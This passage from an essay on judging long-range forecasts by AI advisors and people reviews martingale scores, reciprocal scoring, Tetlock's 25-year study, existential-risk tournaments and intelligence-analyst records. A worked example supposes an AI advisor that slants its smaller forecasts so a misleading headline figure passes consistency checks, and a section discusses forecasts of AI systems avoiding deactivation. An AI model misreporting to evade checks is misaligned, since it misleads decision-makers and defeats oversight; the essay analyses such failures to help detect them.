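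He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models more directly. They measured how well the opinion a model expresses at the start of its reasoning predicts how that opinion later changes. A score of zero means that the starting opinion does not predict the change. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model becomes more confident in its first opinion as it reasons. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject.

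On forecasting questions, the average score was 0.037, which means that if one first answer is 20 points higher than another, the next revision is about 0.7 points higher too. This can add up over many steps of reasoning. The setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, so the drift doesn't seem to be a useful correction of overly cautious first answers. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

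He et al. used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and had another model rate how confident each passage sounded. They looked at changes within a single piece of reasoning, with no news arriving along the way. The result is a reason to be wary of long arguments that end in great confidence, but it doesn't show how an advisor would revise a forecast between 2027 and 2029.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times with its earlier answers kept in the context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. These were common-sense questions rather than forecasts, but an official who wants to track an advisor's view over time should probably start a new conversation on each date, so that earlier answers don't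 affect later ones.

### Agreement with other forecasters

When no outcome is available, a tester can use other people's forecasts instead. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and closer predictions earn better scores. Karger and colleagues want to use this method for questions that may take decades to resolve.

The method relies on the forecasters being unable to coordinate. Suppose two panels work separately on the chip question, and each knows the other is careful and well informed. A panel trying to guess the other's answer has little to use except the evidence about chips, so its best guess is usually its own honest estimate. The panels get their scores as soon as both have answered, and careless work lowers those scores.

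But a forecast's score depends only on how close it is to the other panel's answer. Suppose the true chance of a secure supply is 30%, and both panels say 51% because they have read the same optimistic industry reports. Each gets a perfect score. A member who spots the mistake and says 30% gets a penalty of 0.21², or 0.044, so if she understands the scoring, she will say 51% too.

The gap between two forecasts is a worse guide to their error when the forecasters are similar. Each forecaster's error has a part that all of them share and a part that is individual. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 15 points and the individual part has a standard deviation of 5, a forecast is typically wrong by about 16 points, but two forecasts typically differ by only about 7. Averaging more forecasters of the same kind removes the individual part but leaves the shared 15 points.

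Language models are trained on much of the same text, and several products may run on the same underlying model, so their shared error could be large. A model may also predict another model's answer accurately without any analysis of chips, because its own answer would be similar. Using a human panel as the standard avoids this, but then an advisor that is better informed than the panel has to match the panel's less informed answers to score well.

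People also judge forecasters by whether the consensus later moves towards them, which Lewis explains is misleading. Suppose the consensus gives each of ten events a well-calibrated 90% chance, and nine of them happen. An advisor that says 99% every time will see the consensus move towards it on those nine. It will appear to have been ahead of everyone, but its average Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the consensus score of 0.090.

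Agreement is better evidence when the forecasters have worked from different information, for example when an engineer has studied the plants and an economist has studied the rival's trade policy. Disagreement can be even more useful. If the advisor says 51% and a panel with the same evidence says 20%, at least one of them is wrong, and the leader can ask both which step of the plan explains the difference.

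### A false view that passes

A leader can reject some advice with these tests alone. In the earlier example, the advisor gave a 51% chance of a secure supply and a 60% chance of an insecure one, and the second answer implies only a 40% chance of success. On the earlier figures, paying the whole subsidy is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%, so the two answers lead to opposite decisions. She can't use that advisor for this decision, even if its record on interest rates is good.

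The same checks can expose a crude attempt to mislead her. Suppose an advisor tries to promote the subsidy by raising its headline forecast from 51% to 65%, but answers the smaller questions honestly. Its figures for the yield target still imply 51%, so it fails the expected-evidence check. To pass, it would have to slant the smaller answers to match.

It could do that by changing only the link between yield and security. Suppose the true chance of a secure supply is 35% if the plants meet their yield target and 15% if they miss it. With a 60% chance of meeting the target, the plan's true chance of success is 27%. The advisor instead gives 65% and 30% for the two cases, which makes 51% overall. It may be lying, or it may believe the industry reports.

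The model's answers are consistent with each other because they all come from one coherent set of probabilities. Its forecast of the yield target is correct, so it will also do well when that question resolves in 2029. After that result, its forecast for 2036 has a 60% chance of moving to 65% and a 40% chance of moving to 30%. The average is still 51%, and the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.029. Other models that learned from the same reports will agree with it.

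The mistake is entirely in what a good yield would mean for 2036, and none of these tests checks that against actual events. The leader can ask what else should happen by 2031 or 2033 if a good yield does lead to a secure supply, such as long-term orders from domestic manufacturers. That gives her more milestones, but she then has to wait to see whether they are met.

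## Human long-range forecasts that have come due

In 1988 and 1997, people who followed world politics gave probabilities for events up to 25 years away, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system, so human forecasts are the best evidence on how far ahead short-range forecasting skill extends.

No data set seems to contain the same people's answers to hundreds of comparable questions, some about next year and some about the next decade. With one, researchers could calculate the correlation between short-range and long-range skill, for which the leader could only assume a value between 0.1 and 0.6. Existing data sets are smaller or cover shorter horizons, and most compare groups of people or kinds of question rather than following individual forecasters.

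### Why older forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser tried to score old forecasts for it, including those published in the 1960s about the year 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

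Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

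Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if she was 50% sure of each and badly if she was 90% sure. Most exercises also had no simple method to compare the forecasters against, so a high share of correct answers may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser's example of an easy question is whether world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises went back to check the results, so the participants may have had little reason to try hard.

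When one method beat another, it is hard to find out why, because the exercises were rarely experiments. A foundation that makes different kinds of forecasts, with different training, can't be sure that the lessons would apply to it, and a government with an AI advisor can be even less sure.

Muehlhauser thought that the tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these faults. The Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, measured how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. Roughly 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days, which is decent evidence that proven skill can last for a year. But most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, and 375 days is only about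 a tenth of the chip plan's length.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nearly all the candidates were countries that had, or might plausibly start, a weapons programme. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move.

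The researchers picked subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. They counted people as specialists if their work had dealt with the subject, and by that definition there were 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and everyone else had 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists' advantage came mostly from discrimination, meaning they were better at telling which countries would build a bomb. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

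| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Always forecasting no change | Always forecasting the true share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
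| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half that of a baseline that forecast the true share, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, people's error was a third lower than the baseline's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

With each extra year of horizon, the forecasters' average Brier score rose by about 0.005 on borders and 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Error therefore grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, though this ratio is rough because each rate has a standard error of 0.001. Between 5 and 25 years, the forecasters' error grew by 0.09 on borders and 0.04 on nuclear weapons, while the baseline's error grew by 0.08 on both. The gap therefore does not seem to arise just because border changes became harder to predict at longer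 horizons.

Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may come from the underlying science. Building a bomb takes known steps in nuclear engineering, while political science has fewer lasting principles about when borders change. They suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. In 1997, one participant singled out South Asia and North Korea and judged that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later.

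The chip plan contains both kinds of problem. Yields depend on engineering, and what an advisor knows about them in 2027 may stay useful for a long time. Predicting the rival state's behaviour is more like answering the border questions, where specialist knowledge did not help even with forecasts five years ahead.

### How far the 25-year study can be trusted

The group that was ahead on nuclear weapons at 5 years was still ahead at 25, while neither group had a clear lead on borders at either horizon. Both results fit the idea that a short-range advantage lasts if it comes from durable knowledge of the subject. But these are only two observations, and the study compares specialists with non-specialists as groups. It does not report whether the individuals with the best 5-year scores also had the best 25-year scores, which someone choosing an advisor by its record would want to know.

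The specialists' short-range advantage on nuclear weapons also depends heavily on Pakistan, whose 1998 tests were the only event in the 5-year nuclear data that happened. Specialists had given it 58% on average and the others 38%. The same tests settled the 10-year and 25-year questions about Pakistan, and the instructions required each person's probability to stay level or rise with the horizon. Anyone who gave Pakistan 60% within 5 years had to give it at least 60% within 25. Part of the link between short-range and long-range accuracy therefore comes from the study's design. An AI advisor's short-range forecasts of interest rates have no such overlap with its forecasts of the chip supply in 2036.

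Even over 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's that same year. The averages and spreads that Tetlock and colleagues report imply that about half of the specialists' advantage on the 25-year forecasts came from these three countries. If India had not tested in 1998, the study's results might have been quite different.

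The statistical tests count the 42 nuclear questions at three horizons as 126 separate comparisons. On that basis, the specialists' lead has a t-statistic of 4.5, where about 2 is the usual threshold, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But the three horizons for one country are closely related, and dividing the number of comparisons by three would lower the t-statistic to about 2.6. That is still fairly convincing for these countries, but it is weaker evidence about specialists in general, because there were only 15 of them.

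Forecasters could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the instructions told them to round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding can exaggerate a difference between groups. If one group believes that a country has a 4% chance of testing a bomb and another believes 6%, they have to answer 0% and 10%. If the country does not test, their Brier scores differ by 0.01, while scores based on their actual beliefs would have differed by only 0.002. Rounding can also hide a difference, because 0.5% and 4% both become zero. The overall gap between specialists and others was 0.023, so rounding can't explain all of it, but it makes the exact size of the gap unreliable. It also makes the data nearly useless for judging probabilities of rare disasters.

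The 1997 group forecast one disaster directly, the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Nuclear specialists put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). So even someone who fully trusted the specialists' record would learn hardly anything from it about the risk of nuclear war by 2097.

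The average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Averaging helped more at longer horizons, and the gain was largest at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues attributed whatever long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also fitted a curve to the results at 5, 10 and 25 years and projected that forecasts about borders would be no better than assigning 50% to every question at just after 50 years. That projection is uncertain because it rests on three points and extends to about twice the longest range they measured.

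### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise has begun to produce results. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines ranging from a couple of years away to 2100, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

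Superforecasters and specialists, each scored on questions in their own field, were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued, and simple methods do well on both. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. The participants were selected and motivated, and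 they were forecasting at most three years ahead, so an AI advisor that has only beaten other advisors on such questions may still be no better than extending the current trend.

The similar overall scores conceal opposite mistakes. On AI, the superforecasters were much further off:

| Result that AI systems reached by July 2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
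| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On climate technology, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

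In these examples, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. If the institute had asked more questions about AI and fewer about climate, the specialists would probably have scored better overall. A general habit of expecting little change will look like skill or a serious failing depending on the field.

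The AI results favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters'. On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and on the other three questions the ratio was between 2.2 and 3.5. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Together they probably favour the specialists by a ratio much closer to one of these than to their product, which is about 65 to 1.

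### What accurate forecasters believe about 2100

The institute also tested whether accuracy on the resolved questions was related to beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs. Nobody knows whose beliefs about 2100 are right, so nobody can calculate a correlation between accuracy at the two horizons. The result therefore doesn't prove that short-range accuracy fails to carry over to long-range questions.

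A strong correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts would not have shown which long-range forecasts were right either. Suppose the most accurate quarter of forecasters had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the least accurate quarter at 10%. A leader could take that as a reason to believe 1%, but only if she already assumed that short-range accuracy carries over. With a correlation near zero, even that assumption would not narrow the range of opinions, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters believe much the same things.

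The result doesn't rule out a modest connection. Thirty-eight questions, several of them related, measure a person's accuracy poorly. If the reliability of the scores is 0.5, as in the earlier example of choosing among many advisors, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute could easily have missed a connection of that size.

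Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate also did little to bring the tournament's specialists and superforecasters closer together. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long range. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing miss any time soon.

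If people with opposite views of 2100 make similar forecasts for 2025, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the 2025 results can't show which of them is right. To learn more, the organisers would need early questions on which the two sides disagree.

Some questions that resolve in 2030 may do this. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute also plans to use the 2030 results to compare accuracy at short horizons with accuracy at five to eight years. That would be the first such comparison for individuals in the tournament, and it would approach the horizon of a ten-year strategy.

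### AI specialists and the pace of AI

The forecasts about AI did not improve much after forecasters had seen the first misses. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

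That miss sounds larger than it was. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article, so 33% means five problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Solving two more than that looked like five years of progress because the set was so small.

A survey in April and May 2026 had a similar result on a more robust measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before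 the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts were not yet wrong, but most of the growth expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

Not every forecaster has underestimated AI test scores. In December 2024, a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025, and later found that they were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. One person's handful of forecasts is weak evidence against the pattern in the panels.

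Mistakes about the speed of a trend grow much larger the further ahead a forecast looks. Someone who expects a quantity to double every eight months, when it actually doubles every four, will be too low by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 23 after three. A one-year record on short-range questions about the same trend can expose this error early, but several hundred questions about other subjects would probably never reveal it.

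Some panellists have revised their long-range views. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where credit cards count as a 7 and electricity as an 8. Specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups. These revisions may be a sensible response to the evidence, but nothing before 2040 can show whether they were the right size.

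### Why distant questions can look easier

Public forecasting websites have far more data than these studies. Rethink Priorities calculated average Brier scores (lower is better) for PredictionBook forecasts by horizon. They were 0.162 under one year, 0.162 at one to three years, 0.149 at three to five years, and 0.140 beyond five. If these scores are taken at face value, people forecast the distant future better than the near future.

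The explanation is almost certainly that the questions differ. People tend to ask about close contests when the answer is due next month and about unlikely upheavals when it is years away. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates wins a close election? | 0.22, six months before | 0.15, one week before |
| Does a stable government collapse within five years? | 0.06, five years before | 0.02, one year before |

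On each question, the later forecast is better. But forecasts made a year or more ahead have a better average score (0.04) than those made within six months (about 0.19), because all the distant forecasts concern an event that almost everyone expects not to happen. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Rethink Priorities checked whether more experienced forecasters had answered the long-range questions and found much the same mix of people at every horizon.

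The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separated these effects using about 45,000 forecasts each from PredictionBook and Metaculus. Across all forecasts, horizon and Brier score were practically uncorrelated (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). The expected pattern, in which forecasts made closer to resolution are generally more accurate, appeared only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question.

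A government that compares an advisor's scores at different horizons should use the same kind of question at each one. If its ten-year questions are about revolutions and its one-month questions are about interest rates, an advisor may get excellent ten-year scores just by answering "no" every time, because revolutions are rare.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts stop being better than chance. For PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days, from the same data. Comparing forecasts within questions, one curve gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years. The answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve that the analyst chooses, so a government should be very suspicious of anyone who extends an advisor's one-year results to ten years in this way.

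Calibration shows a clearer pattern. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts were very well calibrated at horizons under a year, but at longer horizons events happened less often than the forecasts implied. PredictionBook users at every level of experience, including those who had made over 100 predictions, also overestimated how often events more than a year away would happen. Rethink Priorities suspects that people neglect base rates and hesitate to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years in which to happen.

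For the leader, this is a more useful warning than the average scores. The forecasts were extremely well calibrated over a year but consistently biased at longer horizons, which the short-range results alone would not have shown. Rethink Priorities fitted a rough correction to half of the PredictionBook data. It lowers an 80% forecast to 74% at horizons under a year and to 58% beyond five years. Rethink Priorities advises readers to treat these corrections cautiously, since they did not work especially well on the other half of the data. But the chip strategy also depends on something happening, in this case a secure supply, and supporters of a plan can usually find plausible reasons to expect what it needs.

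### A government that scored its own analysts

Intelligence analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and ministers, while hobbyists on a website face few consequences when they are wrong, so the analysts' record may be a better guide to how an official advisor performs. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. They attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, but these numbers did not appear in the finished reports.

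The forecasts were very accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.074, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. When an event that happened is paired at random with one that did not, the analysts had given the first a higher probability about 94% of the time. Their calibration error was 0.016. By Mandel and Barnes's measure, the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's original study of political experts.

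Part of that difference may come from how the analysts phrased their forecasts. One example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch a war in the next six months. Another gives a 90% chance that distrust will keep two parties from forming a stronger alliance. Both predict that little will change, but only the second counts as a forecast of an event that happened. Always betting on the status quo would get both right. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with that strategy, so it is hard to know how much of the 76% reflects special knowledge.

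They also left out forecasts worded too vaguely to score. About 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts had no number, and about 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. The Brier score rose but was still good when the ambiguous outcomes were counted as partly right or uncertain (0.090) and when the vague forecasts were treated as 50% (0.097).

Forecasts for the next six months were not detectably more accurate than those for six months to about a year. As on the websites, though, analysts may have made different kinds of forecasts at the two horizons. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones. The word "strategic" in the unit's name refers to its subjects and readers, and the study includes no forecasts on a five-year or ten-year scale.

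The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. The correction that worked best raised their 75% forecasts to about 90% and reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Rethink Priorities' rough correction for PredictionBook forecasts beyond five years would lower the same 75% to 54%. So if a government concluded from a short-range record that its advisor was underconfident, applying the same correction to forecasts for 2036 could make them worse. Mandel and Barnes warn against using their correction for another organisation without first studying that organisation's forecasts.

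Mandel and Barnes (2017) followed up in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* with 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, this time expressed in words such as "likely" instead of numbers. They could score 2,013 of them after translating the words into probabilities. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. Skill was just as good on the reports' key judgments as on the rest, which is evidence that trivial forecasts had not inflated the scores. The Canadian tracking has since become a long-term study, which Mandel and Irwin (2021) describe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

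Mandel and Barnes began their 2014 study with 3,881 judgments, but a large share were never scored. About 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and 25% explained why something had happened or was happening. A leader choosing a chip strategy depends heavily on both kinds, because she needs to know why the rival is acting as it is and what it will do if her government builds the plants.

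## Cases in which milestones were used to judge a long-range claim

A record of accurate forecasts, such as the Canadian analysts', cannot show how closely a milestone is tied to a plan's final outcome. Someone has to establish that link separately. Researchers have tried to establish it in a dispute over whether AI will destroy humanity and in the grading of a well-known scenario of AI progress. In both cases the link is a matter of argument. Medical researchers, who have used early results to judge drugs for decades, can often test the link by comparing those results with how many patients eventually died.

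### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its persuasion tournament by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on evidence that would change either side's mind.

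Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Neither group moved far in eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried specialists' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the specialists lowered their estimates, but three of those six credited new interest in AI risk from governments and the public rather than the sceptics' arguments.

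The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe after a "no", so that the two chances of catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each answer, averaged to the participant's original estimate.

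One question stood out for bringing the two sides closer. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a worried participant with the alias Yael:

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe, before the answer | Catastrophe, after "yes" | Catastrophe, after "no" |
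|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a "no", which both consider more likely, would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two results by a compromise between the pair's probabilities, about 22% for "yes", and report an expected gap of 21.5 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7, probably because their method uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement. By either figure, the best question from two months of work would be expected to reduce a 22.7-point disagreement by about one point.

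Even that one-point narrowing depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael's two conditional forecasts average to her current 22.9%, as coherent forecasts must, so by her own figures she should expect no narrowing. By Blake's figures the gap should shrink by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks a "yes" is only half as likely and so expects Yael to be reassured more often than she expects to be. The expected narrowing comes only from their disagreement about what METR will find. By Yael's figures, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of catastrophe, which is weak evidence even to someone who is already worried.

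Resolving a question can also widen a disagreement, by the same arithmetic. Another question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A worried participant called Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, gave a "yes" a 20% chance. Riley would drop to 15% after a "yes" and rise to about 34% after a "no". A sceptic called Claire, who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, gave a "yes" a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. If Claire is right about the researchers, Riley will probably end up more worried, and the gap between them will grow.

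Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for these small effects. They may have missed better questions, and they didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. Very low estimates also limit how much a forecaster can expect to learn. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would contradict that estimate by giving more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%, because those cases alone would contribute more than 0.1% to the overall estimate.

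The two groups may also disagree mainly about what happens after 2030. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. If their forecasts diverge in the 2040s, an event in 2029 may settle few of their disagreements.

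The link between METR's finding and a catastrophe is therefore weak. The only evidence for it is what 22 people said they would believe, and they may not change their minds as they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves open how far people should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be better.

### Measuring how informative a question is

The institute ranks the questions by Value of Information, which is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from learning a question's answer. It also expresses this as a percentage of the maximum, which is the improvement the forecaster would expect from learning the final outcome itself.

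In the chip plant example, a leader who puts the chance of a secure supply in 2036 at 51% expects a logarithmic score of 0.693 (lower is better). If the plants hit their yield target, her estimate rises to 65% and her expected score becomes 0.647, while a miss lowers them to 30% and 0.611. With a 60% chance of hitting the target, her expected score after the yield result averages 0.633, an improvement of 0.060. Knowing the 2036 outcome would improve the score by the full 0.693, so the yield result provides 8.7% of the maximum improvement.

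The permit result provides only about 0.1%. The gap between the two branches is seven times as large for yield as for permits, but yield is about 75 times as informative because informativeness grows roughly with the square of the gap.

The table below lists several of the highest-ranked questions from the adversarial collaboration. Each figure is the median for the group that found the question informative. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they are not exactly consistent with one another.

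| Question, resolving by 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe after "yes" | Catastrophe after "no" | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | Worried | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
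| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.5% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. That is sensible, because respected colleagues would presumably have a good reason, but the question doesn't identify the reason, so it is little help to a government looking for warning signs. An advisor on the chip plan could likewise name "most trade experts will agree with me by 2030" as a milestone, and the leader would still not know what to watch for in the plants or the rival state.

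Some popular indicators had no value for the median member of either group. These included American economic growth averaging at least 4% a year and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Each person's own best question had more value, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum for the worried group and 9.5% for the sceptics. The best question differed from person to person, so no single result in 2030 will be that informative to everyone.

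McCaslin and colleagues used the same measure to test the conditional-trees method. They asked specialists to name plausible early events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, then to name later events that could follow on each branch. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight forecasters with superforecaster-level records then rated.

The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided 6.3% of the maximum. The second-best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites provided 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison provided more than any of those ten.

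The interviews evidently help. The questions they produced were on average nine times as informative as the popular questions, a difference that is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.025). But the popular questions provided almost no information, so the interview questions still provided little. The ratings also come from eight people who made very quick judgments about very small probabilities. Even so, a government could copy the procedure at modest cost by asking a few chip engineers and trade specialists what they would need to see by 2029 to change their minds about 2036, and having other people rate the answers.

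### How the AI 2027 scenario got a grade

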